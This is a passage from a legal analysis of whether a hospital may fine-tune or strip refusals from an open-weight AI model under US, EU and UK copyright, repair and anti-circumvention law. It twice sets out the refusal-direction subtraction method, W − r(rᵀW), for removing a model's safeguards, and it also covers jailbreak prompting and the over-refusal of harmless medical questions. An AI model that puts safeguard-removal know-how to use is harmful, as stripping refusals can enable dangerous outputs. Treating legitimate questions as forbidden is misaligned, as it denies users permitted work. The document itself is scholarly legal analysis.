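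Running the altered model raises fewer difficulties for an owner. Loading a program into memory is the kind of copying that CONTU had in mind, and the court in *Krause* read "in no other manner" as limiting the owner to the type of use for which the developer made the program. Using the model to answer the hospital staff's questions fits that limit, but offering it as a paid public chatbot might not, depending on how broadly a court described the original use. A licensee, by contrast, needs the licence's permission even to load the model, as Callahan notes, so a hospital that had lost its licence could infringe by switching the model on.

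A hospital that can't use section 117 might avoid making an adaptation. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), Nintendo sued over the Game Genie, a device that sat between a game cartridge and the console. It replaced certain values passing between them, which could give a player extra lives, but left the cartridge unchanged. The court held that the altered display was not a derivative work because it had no concrete or permanent form. Players therefore didn't infringe Nintendo's copyright, and Galoob, which marketed the device, wasn't liable for helping them.

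Some fine-tuning works much like the Game Genie. In low-rank adaptation, a popular method that takes relatively little computing power, the original weights stay fixed and training produces a small separate file of adjustments, often called an adapter. When the model runs, the software can calculate the effects of the original weights and the adapter separately and add the results, so no altered set of weights exists. If the hospital merges the adapter into the weights and saves the result, it has a permanent altered copy and can no longer rely on *Galoob*.

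The hospital can claim fair use whether or not it owns its copy, and whether the weights are a program or data. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. In *Google v. Oracle*, Google copied about 11,500 lines, or 0.4%, of the Java software so that programmers could use familiar commands when writing for Android phones. The Supreme Court gave weight to the functional nature of those lines and to the new platform Google built with them.

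Weights are at least as functional as the commands Google copied, but the hospital copies all of the weights. The hospital's purpose may also count for less since *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that adding new expression is not enough when a commercial use shares the original's purpose. The altered model is still used as an assistant, as the original was. The hospital's strongest argument is probably that it does little harm to the developer's market, because it keeps the altered model to itself and the original was free. That argument would be weaker against a developer that charged for permission to modify.

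### Publishing the altered weights

Under section 117(b), the hospital can transfer its adapted model only with the copyright owner's authorisation. It can transfer exact copies without that authorisation, but only along with the original copy and as part of a transfer of all rights in the program. A hospital selling an old server would therefore have to wipe the altered model from it first, unless the licence said otherwise. MIT and Apache licences give this authorisation, on conditions such as keeping the copyright notice and, under Apache, marking changed files.

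The first sale doctrine lets people resell their books, but it may not help the hospital. It dates from *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), in which a publisher printed a notice in a novel that any shop selling it for less than a dollar would infringe copyright. The Supreme Court held that copyright gave the publisher no control over resale. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute the next year, and it is now in section 109.

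A post on the law blog internetcases, *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), questioned on the day of the *Vernor* ruling how much the first-sale doctrine still mattered, because it concerns physical copies and software was moving online. A company called ReDigi later tried to apply the doctrine to files by running a market for second-hand music downloads. Its software deleted each song from the seller's computer as it moved the song to ReDigi's server. In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), the appeals court in New York held that this still made a new copy on the server, and that first sale limits only the copyright holder's right to distribute copies, not the right to make them. Uploading a model to Hugging Face is even less like a second-hand sale, because the uploader also keeps the original. At most, the doctrine would let the hospital sell a disk holding the unaltered model, if the hospital owned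 that copy.

That leaves fair use, which is a weaker defense for publishing a modified model than for changing one privately. Other users can adopt the published model in place of the original, and the developer may lose paying customers for its hosted or commercial versions. If the hospital's only permission comes from section 117, it should keep the altered weights in-house.

### Publishing only the difference

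The hospital could instead publish a file containing only the differences between the altered weights and the original ones. Anyone who has the original model can add these differences to its weights to get the altered model, but the file can't be run on its own. An adapter is a compact version of such a file.

*Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) is the closest precedent and favours the developer. FormGen owned the rights to the video game *Duke Nukem 3D*, which came with a tool for building new levels. Micro Star collected 300 levels that players had posted online and sold them on a CD. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for where the game should place its pictures, but the court still found infringement. It distinguished *Galoob* because the files described the new displays in exact detail and in permanent form, and it regarded the levels as unauthorised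 sequels to the Duke Nukem story.

Like the level files in *Micro Star*, a file of weight differences is permanent and works only with the original. But the decision in *Micro Star* depended on the game's story, with its hero and setting, which the level files continued. Weights contain no story, so a court would have to decide what protected expression the difference file carries over. It is hard to identify any in ordinary fine-tuning, because subtracting the original weights leaves a record of what the hospital's own training changed.

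Safeguard removal can produce a different sort of file. One common method finds the pattern in a model's internal signals that accompanies refusal, then subtracts the component of the weights that produces it. If r is that pattern, written as a unit-length column vector, then each affected block of weights W becomes W − r(rᵀW). The modifier calculates the difference, −r(rᵀW), directly from the developer's weights, so a developer could argue that a file of these differences contains a portion of the original, though a very small one.

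If the difference file contains nothing protected, publishing it does not transfer an adaptation, so section 117(b) does not apply. The developer would then have to show that people who download the file infringe when they add it to their own copies, and that the hospital is responsible for helping them. Downloaders who own their copies could invoke section 117(a), while those with only a restrictive licence would have to rely on fair use.

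## The right to correct and alter software in Europe

A hospital in Brussels making the same change would have an easier start because it would not need to prove that it owned its copy. Under EU law, a "lawful acquirer" of a computer program may alter it without permission, including to correct errors, where that is necessary to use it for its intended purpose. The hospital would argue that refusing to discuss lethal doses is an error, and the developer would reply that the model is doing what its makers trained it to do. As in the United States, the hospital needs this right only if copyright covers weights, and the right applies only if weights are a program.

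### What the Software Directive reserves and permits

The rules are in *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the Software Directive, which restates a directive from 1991. Article 4 gives the copyright owner control over copying a program, altering it in any way and distributing it to the public. Copying includes the temporary copies that a computer makes when it loads and runs the program. Articles 5 and 6 set limits on that control, and a contract can override only one of them:

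| Provision | What it permits | Can a contract override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1) | Copying and altering a program where necessary to use it for its intended purpose, including to correct errors | Partly |
| Article 5(2) | Making a back-up copy where necessary for use | No |
| Article 5(3) | Observing, studying and testing how the program works while running it | No |
| Article 6 | Translating a program's code where indispensable to make other software work with it | No |

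The hospital needs the exception in Article 5(1), which applies only "in the absence of specific contractual provisions". Article 8 voids any contract term that conflicts with the other three exceptions, but it does not cover this one. Yet according to recital 13, in the Directive's preamble, a contract may not prohibit anyone from loading and running a lawfully acquired program or from correcting its errors. The recital is hard to reconcile with the articles, and the Court of Justice had to choose between them in 2021.

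Article 5(3) lets researchers observe and test a program to learn the principles behind it, and no licence can take that right away. This seems to cover finding the pattern that accompanies a model's refusals, which researchers do by running the model on many prompts and recording its internal signals. It does not cover subtracting the pattern, because Article 5(3) does not permit alteration.

None of the four exceptions permits distribution to the public, so even a hospital with a clear right to alter its model would need the developer's permission to upload the altered version.

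### Whether a free download is enough

The Directive does not define "lawful acquirer", but the Court of Justice dealt with the term in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012). Oracle's customers downloaded its programs under licences with no time limit, and UsedSoft, a German firm, resold licences that customers no longer wanted. Under Article 4(2), the first sale of a copy in the EU ends the copyright owner's control over distributing that copy, except by rental. Oracle argued that this rule did not apply to licences for downloaded programs.

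In *UsedSoft*, the European court held that a company sells a copy, and transfers ownership of it, when it supplies the copy with an unlimited right to use it for a fee. The court reasoned that suppliers could otherwise avoid the rule merely by calling the contract a licence. In *Vernor*, by contrast, the American court counted the developer's use of the word "licence" in the developer's favour. The European court also held that later buyers of an unlimited licence are lawful acquirers under Article 5(1).

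A free download probably isn't a sale. The court accepted that the download might be free, but it required a fee for the right to use the program, large enough to give the owner a return corresponding to the copy's economic value. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays for neither the download nor the right to use it. The hospital could argue that the developer gains in other ways, for example by attracting customers to its paid services, but that is a very broad reading of "fee". The developer of a free model therefore most likely keeps control over the distribution of every copy.

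The hospital can still be a lawful acquirer without a sale. Recital 13 covers acts by a lawful acquirer "including when a copy of the program has been sold", which implies that people can acquire copies in other ways. The hospital has surely acquired a model lawfully if it downloads it from the developer's page, on the developer's terms. Its position is weaker if it got the model from an unauthorised upload. The later buyers in *UsedSoft* depended on an earlier sale by the copyright owner, and a free model may never have been sold.

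### Selor's faulty function

The leading case on correcting errors is *Top System v Belgium* (2021). Selor, which recruits staff for Belgium's federal authorities, used applications that the company Top System had built for it, partly from Top System's own framework software. In 2008 the two sides exchanged emails about faults in some of the applications. They could not agree on a solution, and Top System sued in 2009. It accused Selor of decompiling the framework, which means using software to reconstruct readable source code from the object code that a computer runs. Selor admitted decompiling part of the framework to disable a defective function.

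The Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, including by disabling a function that stops the application from working properly. It rejected Top System's argument that the law allowed decompiling only to make other software work with the program. The Court defined an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction, and added that the defect must affect the program's use for its intended purpose.

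Under the court's ruling, a purchaser who decompiles a program may use the resulting code only to correct errors, and may not distribute it without permission. A purchaser who already has access to the source code has no need to decompile. Selor had only a licence to use the applications, but nobody disputed that it was a lawful acquirer. The case therefore supports applying the right to licensees, but does not settle how far the term "lawful acquirer" extends.

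Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court of Justice, thought that a licence could ban error correction altogether, because a preamble cannot override the articles that follow it. The Court disagreed and, relying on the preamble, held that a licence cannot ban all error correction. The parties may still agree on how errors are corrected, for example by leaving maintenance to the copyright owner.

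This ruling would cause problems for a developer that releases weights under a ban on all modification and offers no maintenance, because its users would have no way to get errors fixed. The developer could defend the ban more easily if it committed to fixing the errors users report.

A hospital that breaks a valid restriction faces a claim for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. In a 2019 case about Free Mobile, a French telephone operator accused of altering software it used under licence, the Court of Justice treated such a modification as copyright infringement, according to Agence Europe's *Modification of software by a licensee constitutes copyright infringement*.

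### Whether a refusal is an error

Szpunar's opinion in *Top System* anticipated a dispute like the one between the hospital and the developer. He wrote that a user may regard a function as an error even though the program's author intended it. He therefore judged errors against the program's purpose, as defined by the author or agreed between the supplier and customer. He added that an improvement on that purpose is not a correction, even if it only brings an old program up to date. The judges also tied errors to the intended purpose but did not decide who defines it.

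A model that refuses to help make a nerve agent is almost certainly working as intended. The developer trained it to refuse such requests, and nobody could reasonably think the developer released it for weapons work. Removing the refusal gives the model a new use instead of restoring an old one. Article 5(1) would not cover that change, even for someone with a good reason to make it, such as a laboratory that designs nerve agent detectors.

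A refusal to tell a doctor the maximum safe dose of paracetamol, by contrast, is a defect in the court's sense if the developer promoted the model for medical work or published guidelines under which it should answer such questions. The refusal then departs from the developer's own account of the model, probably because training the model to refuse dangerous requests also made it refuse harmless ones. The developer could not win merely by denying the defect. Top System denied that its framework contained an error, but an expert's report in the Belgian proceedings found one.

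The toxicologists' question about lethal doses is a harder case. The question is lawful and the hospital needs the answer, but the refusal is not necessarily an error. It may be deliberate, because a developer whose model cannot tell a toxicologist from someone planning suicide may have decided that it should refuse both. If the developer never published a policy, a court would have to infer one from other evidence, such as whether the model readily discusses similar poisons. A licence term against weakening safeguards would suggest that the developer wanted to keep the model's refusals in general, though not that it wanted this particular one.

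Even if the refusal is an error, the hospital may make only the change needed to correct it. If standing instructions explaining who the users are get the model to answer, the hospital doesn't need to alter the weights. If they don't, a little extra training on toxicology questions is easier to justify than subtracting the refusal pattern, because subtraction weakens all kinds of refusals, including those that work as the developer intended. Article 5(1) might therefore protect a narrow repair but not most safeguard removal.

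Szpunar would probably see teaching the model a new language or specialism as an improvement, although the American court in *Krause* allowed added capabilities. The hospital could reply that error correction is only one example of using a program for its intended purpose. Developers publish some models in an unfinished "base" form so that others can train them further, and fine-tuning is the intended purpose of those models. A developer that wants people to fine-tune its model will usually permit it in the licence anyway.

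### Changing a program's data while it runs

All of this assumes that weights are a program. The most relevant European ruling on what counts as one is *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe* (2024), usually called *Sony v Datel*. Datel sold cheat software for Sony's PlayStation Portable console. In the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge*, the software removed the limits on a speed booster and unlocked drivers whom players otherwise had to earn with points. It ran alongside the game and changed the game's variables, which are values stored temporarily in working memory while the game runs. It did not change the game's code.

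The Court of Justice held that the Directive does not protect the content of those variables. The Directive protects source code and object code, because people can use them to reproduce the program, but not the program's functions or the means by which players use those functions. Nobody could rebuild the game from the values that Datel changed, and Datel's software worked only while the game was running. The ruling covers only variables whose content does not enable anyone to reproduce or recreate the program.

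Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had referred the case, dismissed Sony's appeal on July 31, 2025. The judges found that the cheat tools changed how the program ran but not the program itself, according to heise online's *BGH rules against Sony*.

Someone modifying a model would want to argue that weights are like variables, because both are numbers that other code reads as it runs and that no programmer wrote. The Court of Justice described source and object code as instructions for carrying out tasks set by the program's author. That description fits the short program that loads a model better than the weights. Removing safeguards also changes what a model does, and copyright does not protect a program's functions.

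The developer has the stronger argument about the downloaded file. Unlike a game's variables, which are temporary, weights are a permanent file that the developer supplies, and anyone who has that file can reproduce the model. Weights are also complete before anyone uses the model, whereas the German court's official headnote, printed in Betriebs-Berater (2025), describes the variables' content as arising through the player's actions while the game runs.

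On the same day, the same German court, the Bundesgerichtshof, decided *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), which may help developers. A publisher had sued over a browser plug-in that blocks advertisements, claiming that it altered the program behind the publisher's website. The lower courts had dismissed the claim, but the Bundesgerichtshof sent it back to Hamburg for the court there to examine the technology more closely. According to Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?*, the judges told the Hamburg court to consider that the plug-in, unlike Datel's software, might change code generated by the publisher's program and not just temporary data.

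The plug-in may alter bytecode, an intermediate form of a program that other software turns into instructions for the machine. TCI Law's *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not* notes that bytecode may qualify for protection as a program. A developer could compare weights to bytecode, since a computer can't execute either without other software. But bytecode derives from code a programmer wrote, so the comparison doesn't answer the objection that weights have no author.

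Wolters Kluwer also reads *Sony v Datel* as confirming that the Directive protects a program's internal structure and organisation. A developer might argue that this covers its network's design, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the layers. That argument would help against someone who copied the design, but removing safeguards normally leaves the design unchanged.

*Sony v Datel* could be most useful to people who suppress refusals without changing the weights. Suppose a block of weights W turns an incoming signal x into Wx, and r is the refusal pattern, again written as a unit-length column vector. Software running alongside the model can remove the pattern from each result as it appears, which leaves Wx − r(rᵀWx). Permanently changing the block to W − r(rᵀW) gives exactly the same result for every x. But the software leaves the developer's file intact and changes only temporary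 values, which also arise from what the user typed, much as the game's variables arose from the player's actions. An adapter that the user hasn't merged into the weights is in a similar position.

If a court instead decided that weights are data, the developer would lose the Directive's broad control over alterations, and the hospital would lose its right to correct errors. The developer would have to rely on general copyright law or the database right. Szpunar observed in *Top System* that copyright has traditionally controlled alterations of works other than software only once somebody makes the result public. That approach would favour a hospital that keeps its altered model to itself, although saving the altered file might still infringe the right over copying. In *Sony v Datel*, the European Commission asked the court to consider general copyright law as well, but the judges declined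 because the German court had not raised it.

These questions may stay open for some time. The Bundesgerichtshof confirmed in the ad-blocker case that a court can assume a work is protected if the defendant would win anyway. A German judge could therefore rule for someone who modified a model without deciding whether weights are a computer program.

### The United Kingdom

British law has its own versions of these rules, dating from the country's EU membership. They may matter more in practice than the EU's, because the British rule on computer-generated works gives developers a better chance of holding copyright in weights.

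Section 50C of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows a lawful user of a program to copy or adapt it if this is necessary for their lawful use, and gives error correction as an example. A lawful user is anyone with a right to use the program, under a licence or otherwise, so the hospital again does not need to prove ownership. The section refers to the user's lawful use, not the program's intended purpose. A hospital whose licence permits medical work could therefore argue that a model that doesn't answer questions about poisons is no use to its toxicologists until they alter it.

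Section 50C does not help modifiers, however, if the agreement that governs their lawful use prohibits the copying or adaptation, and the section makes no exception for errors. *Top System* might soften this limit, and LexisNexis' *CJEU in Top System v Belgium* (2021) noted the ruling's implications for section 50C. But the Court of Justice decided the case after the end of 2020, when its new rulings stopped binding British courts. A British judge may take *Top System* into account or simply apply the words of the Act. The same is true of *Sony v Datel*.

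Section 50BA is the British counterpart of Article 5(3). It lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it, and section 296A voids any contract term that forbids this. A British researcher can therefore look for the refusal pattern even if the licence forbids it, but a valid ban on modification would probably stop them from removing it from the weights.

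## Right-to-repair laws and the ban on breaking digital locks

The toxicologists might call their change a repair, since it fixes a model that refuses to do its job. Legislatures in Europe and the United States have recently given people rights to repair the things they own. *Right-To-Repair Laws Create Manufacturer Compliance Maze* (Kramer, Lechner and White, 2026) traces the movement behind these laws to independent car mechanics who wanted access to manufacturers' diagnostic software more than 20 years ago. Right-to-repair laws now cover phones and fridges, but the main ones do not cover a downloaded model.

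A separate American law forbids breaking a digital lock, even to repair one's own machine. If safety training counted as a digital lock, removing it could be illegal even if copyright law otherwise allowed the person to change the model.

### What repair statutes require

Repair statutes typically make manufacturers supply owners and independent repairers with parts, tools and manuals. Some also forbid designs that stop independent repairs from working, such as parts pairing, in which a phone rejects a replacement screen until the manufacturer's software approves it.

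| Law | Products it covers | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2024/1799 | Tangible goods on a list that includes washing machines, fridges, phones and servers | Repair goods when consumers ask, sell parts and tools at reasonable prices, and not obstruct repair without a legitimate reason |
| New York's Digital Fair Repair Act (2022) | Products worth at least $10 that depend on digital electronics embedded in or attached to them | Supply parts, tools and manuals on fair terms |
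| California's Right to Repair Act (2023) | Electronics and appliances with a wholesale price of at least $50 | Supply parts, tools and manuals for three or seven years, depending on the price |
| Oregon's Senate Bill 1596 (2024) | Consumer electronics that are tangible personal property | Supply parts, tools and manuals, and not use parts pairing to block repairs |

A file of weights is not tangible and has no electronics in it, so it falls outside all four definitions. The EU directive covers software only if a physical item contains it or connects to it and could not perform its functions without it. Servers are on the directive's list of physical items, but the hospital's server can perform its functions without the model. The directive also gives the right to repair only to consumers, and a hospital is not a consumer.

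A smart speaker with a built-in model is more likely to qualify. Its owner could then demand the means to restore the speaker, but not to make it do something new. The EU directive defines repair as returning a defective product to a condition in which it fulfils its intended purpose. Whether removing a model's refusals counts as repair therefore depends on whether a refusal is a defect, which is disputed.

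The EU may soon widen these duties. On November 3, 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on making consumer electronics, small household appliances and light vehicles such as e-scooters easier to repair, according to Jones Day's *Public Consultation On Ecodesign Requirements On Product Repairability Under The EU ESPR* (2026). The Commission is also asking about software and firmware, but the regulation it would act under applies to physical goods, as Lewis Silkin's *Fix It, Don’t Bin It* (2026) explains.

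Even a repair statute written for AI models might do little for the hospital, which already has the weights and can alter them with free software. It lacks the training data and the training pipeline. A legislature could order developers to hand those over, but they would resist far harder than phone makers have resisted selling replacement screens, and existing repair laws usually give trade secrets some protection.

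### Restoring a model and changing it

American copyright law has its own definition of repair, which came out of a dispute over computer maintenance. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a maintenance company infringed copyright when it switched on a customer's computer, because this loaded the operating system into memory. Congress responded in 1998 with section 117(c), which lets the owner or lessee of a machine have someone switch it on for maintenance or repair. Section 117(d) defines repair as restoring the machine "to the state of working in accordance with its original specifications" and any authorised changes to those specifications.

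Safeguard removal does not meet this definition. The machine is the server, which works to its specifications regardless of which requests the model refuses. If a court treated the model itself as the machine, the developer would point out that the model's specifications include the refusals. In any case, section 117(c) covers only the temporary copy made when the machine starts, which the repairer must destroy afterwards. It would not cover a new set of weights saved to disk.

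Restoring a damaged model is closer to repair. Suppose the hospital trains its model on discharge letters and the model starts to garble drug names. Going back to the original weights is a repair in the everyday sense, but the hospital hardly needs a special right to do it, because it can load the file it started from, and section 117(a) lets an owner keep a backup copy. If the original is gone and the developer no longer offers it, the hospital might retrain the damaged model towards its old behaviour. The purpose would be repair, but retraining would still produce new weights, so the hospital would need permission under the licence or section 117(a).

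Undoing a bad update from the developer fits the definition less well, because an authorised update changes the specifications and undoing it moves the model away from them. Here too, the holder of an open-weight model can in practice keep using the old file. The change that best matches the wording of section 117(d) is restoring refusals that somebody else has removed from a model.

Patent law gives people more freedom to alter what they own. It could apply to open-weight models because a developer may hold patents on its network's design or on a method of running it, whether or not the weights are copyrighted. In *Aro v. Convertible Top Replacement* (1961), the fabric of patented convertible car tops wore out years before the metal frames did. The Supreme Court held that car owners could replace the fabric, because an owner infringes only by reconstructing the patented article, in effect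 making a new one.

Three years later, in *Wilbur-Ellis v. Kuther*, the Court held that a buyer did not infringe a patent by rebuilding used fish-canning machines to pack smaller cans, which it called "kin to repair." Fine-tuning a general-purpose model for toxicology is much more like resizing those machines than replacing worn fabric. Removing safeguards might also count as kin to repair, because the Court considered the machine's useful capacity, not whether the patent owner approved of the new use.

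A patent owner loses its patent rights over an article once it sells it, a rule called exhaustion. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them only once and not to pass them on. Impression Products bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. In *Impression v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights had ended with the first sale despite the customers' promise, although Lexmark could still sue those customers for breach of contract.

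In *LifeScan v. Shasta* (2013), the appeals court for patent cases applied exhaustion to blood glucose meters that their maker had given away. This helps anyone who downloads a model for free, though the developer could argue that it granted a licence and never transferred anything. Exhaustion also covers only the article that changed hands. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a farmer who planted patented soybeans and harvested more had made new patented beans without permission. Someone who uploads an altered model similarly causes new copies to be made.

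Patent law is unlikely to decide many of these disputes. The Apache licence includes a patent licence, and a developer could avoid *Aro* and *Impression*, which are patent cases, by relying on the copyright in its weights.

### Access controls, copy controls and exemptions

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act makes it generally unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024). Congress added the section in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, and it has so far survived free-speech challenges. The encryption on a film disc is a typical access control, because only a player with the right key can play the film.

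Unlike access controls, copy controls let people open a work but limit what they can do with it, for example by preventing them from saving a copy. Congress did not ban the act of breaking a copy control, although the copying that follows may infringe copyright. It did ban making or supplying tools designed mainly to break either kind of control.

*The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a practical guide, points out that the ban on breaking access controls can apply even if the person then uses the work lawfully. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each violation without proving loss. Deliberately violating the ban for profit is a crime that carries up to five years in prison for a first offence.

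Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt classes of works from the ban on breaking digital locks, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. People who want an exemption must show that the ban is likely to hinder lawful uses of those works. The Librarian granted two exemptions in the first round, in 2000, and the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024. An exemption protects only the person who breaks the lock, so the supplier of the tool remains liable.

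Several exemptions let people break digital locks to repair machines. One of them covers hospitals' medical devices, but not an AI model running on a hospital's server. It applies to programs that "are contained in and control the functioning of a lawfully acquired medical device", where breaking the lock is a necessary step in diagnosis, maintenance or repair. Manufacturers' trade associations sued to overturn this exemption, arguing that independent repair firms use the software for the same purpose as its makers and that the *Warhol* decision no longer allows this.

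On September 1, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument, according to LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026). The court accepted that using software as a tool to restore a broken device is a new purpose, and noted that repair firms did not keep copies or create competing versions. A hospital that removes a model's safeguards keeps an altered copy, so that part of the reasoning would not help it. The judges were reviewing whether the Librarian had acted reasonably, and they stressed that they were not deciding a copyright infringement case.

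The exemption is under challenge again. In October 2026 the Copyright Office announced that the Register would recommend renewing every existing exemption except this one. This exemption must go through the full process of evidence and argument because it had drawn "meaningful opposition" (Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The opponents included the device maker Philips and trade groups for the film, music and video game industries, according to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investors' newsletter.

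The exemption for cars, boats and farm vehicles goes further than the one for medical devices. The Library of Congress's 2024 rule lets owners break a digital lock to diagnose or repair a vehicle, or for "lawful modification" of one of its functions. An owner can therefore retune an engine to perform in ways the manufacturer never intended, if the change complies with emissions and safety rules. Gayed reports that the Copyright Office plans to renew this exemption despite carmakers' concerns.

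The vehicle exemption shows that the Librarian can protect alterations as well as repairs. It applies only to programs inside vehicles, so it might let a hospital alter a locked model that controlled some function of an ambulance, but not a model it had downloaded to a server. An equivalent exemption for AI models would help the hospital, but not someone who altered a model to commit a crime, because the word "lawful" would leave every other prohibition in place.

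### The 2024 proposal to exempt AI research

In October 2024, the Librarian rejected the proposal that has come closest to creating an exemption for AI models. It would have let researchers break digital locks to study whether AI systems were trustworthy. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) reports that this research included the study of harmful or undesirable outputs, such as biased or sexually explicit content. The proposal began with a petition from Jonathan Weiss, who warned that biases in generative models could worsen problems related to race, gender and ethnicity, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023).

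The supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, and a group of academics represented by Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre. They wanted the exemption to cover good-faith research on trustworthiness in general, "not limited to security or safety", according to the council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office in support, as did others who argued that researchers need to see how a system can malfunction before anyone can make it safe. Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which arranges for outside hackers to test its clients' systems, welcomed Warner's letter.

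Opponents called the proposal too broad and said it rested on a "sparse, undeveloped record", according to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*. They also objected to what they saw as a late attempt to extend the existing security research exemption to generative models. The Copyright Office seems to have had trouble understanding which locks the researchers meant. At a hearing in April 2024, its staff asked them what the protection measure was, how it would be broken, and whether the copyrighted work was "the system, prompt, or something else" (*Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*).

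Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, recommended refusing the exemption. She found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online platforms, not from copyright law, so "an exemption would not ameliorate their concerns", as Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports. Even with an exemption, a company could still close a researcher's account over the questions they asked. According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, another reason was that there was too little evidence that section 1201 had deterred the research. The U.S. Copyright Office emphasised that a refusal is not a judgment on the merits of the activity, and that petitioners can return with more evidence in the next round.

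Some supporters were pleased with the Copyright Office's reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. If those techniques include prompts that trick a model into answering, this helps people who modify models, because such prompts get around the same refusals that modifiers remove. But courts do not have to follow the Office's view, and prompting a model does not change its weights.

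Exemptions from the current round will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on December 7, 2026. Gayed lists only some of the classes, including captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. None of the classes he lists concerns altering AI models, though one he leaves out might. He also reports that the Office reads an existing exemption as allowing researchers at non-profit institutions to break locks to compile AI training data, but that helps people build models rather than modify them.

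### Whether safety training is a digital lock

The hospital needs an exemption only if removing safeguards breaks a digital lock. Under section 1201, a measure controls access to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access.

Safety training makes a model refuse some requests when it is running, but it does not block access to the model's file as a password would. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read, copy and run all its weights, including those that store the effect of the safety training. When a model refuses to discuss lethal doses, there is normally no key that an authorised user could enter to get the answer.

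Lexmark, the printer company, lost an earlier case on very similar grounds. Its printers worked only with cartridges whose chips passed an electronic check, and Static Control sold chips that imitated Lexmark's. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the check did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. The developer's case is weaker than Lexmark's, because Lexmark's check at least stopped the printer from printing, whereas a model that refuses one question still runs and answers others.

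A modifier might also rely on *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Chamberlain made garage door openers that used a constantly changing code, and Skylink sold a remote control that could open the doors without that code. The court held that section 1201 forbids breaking a lock only where doing so is reasonably related to copyright infringement. Homeowners were entitled to use the software in openers they had bought, so Skylink was not liable. On this view, a hospital could not violate section 1201 by removing refusals if its licence allows modification, but it would be less sure of this if the licence forbids modification, because the change might then infringe copyright.

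In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the appeals court for California and other western states rejected *Chamberlain*'s requirement and held that breaking an access control is unlawful even without any link to infringement. Blizzard used a program called Warden to detect players of its online game *World of Warcraft* who let software play for them, and MDY sold such software. Under this ruling, a permissive licence might not fully protect someone in California who breaks a digital lock on a model.

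But the court found that Warden controlled access only to the live experience of the game world, which depended on Blizzard's servers. Players could reach the game's code and its individual pictures and sounds, which were on their own computers, without passing Warden. MDY was liable for supplying a tool that got players into the live experience.

Downloaded weights are like the code on the player's computer. A developer would have a weaker case for comparing the answers a model refuses to give with the live game, even though users can reach those answers only by getting past the safeguards. Blizzard's staff designed the game world, but a refused answer does not exist until someone prompts the model, and it probably has no human author. It is therefore doubtful that the refusal protects any copyrighted work.

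Song lyrics are a possible exception, because a model may have memorised a copyrighted song that its safety training stops it from reciting. But the training would count as an access control only if the lyrics' owner had authorised the means of getting past it, which seems unlikely unless the developer had an arrangement with the music publisher. The training is easier to describe as a copy control, since it limits reproduction of the lyrics. The hospital could then remove it without violating section 1201. A person who supplied a tool made mainly to extract lyrics could be liable, but a general tool for removing refusals has a different main purpose.

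Developers may have a stronger claim if they train models to resist modification. If copyright covers the weights, the developer has the exclusive right to adapt them, and training that makes fine-tuning fail arguably limits the exercise of that right. Such training could then qualify as a copy control, unlike ordinary safety training, which doesn't stop anyone from changing the weights. Again, the risk would fall on those who publish tools for defeating the resistance, not on the hospital that uses one. No court appears to have considered this argument.

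Encrypted weights are much closer to the film disc. A developer could distribute a model as an encrypted file that loads only on approved machines, which hold the key. Section 1201 expressly lists decrypting an encrypted work as a form of circumvention. If the hospital extracted the key to decrypt the weights, it would probably violate the section in California, even if its only aim was to teach the model toxicology. Under *Chamberlain*, it could still argue that its intended change was lawful.

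Even encryption gives developers only limited legal control over people who modify their models. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, so if weights have no copyright, the section does not forbid breaking a lock that covers the weights alone. A developer could try to avoid this by encrypting the weights together with code that its programmers wrote. A court would then have to decide whether someone who wanted only the weights had unlawfully gained access to the code. Anyone who receives an unencrypted copy from somebody else can modify it without breaking a lock.

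## Licence terms that forbid removing safeguards

A developer that releases weights without a digital lock can still use the licence to discourage people from removing safeguards. For example, under the October 24, 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement, users who disable a model's safeguards without substituting similar ones lose their rights to the model.

### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

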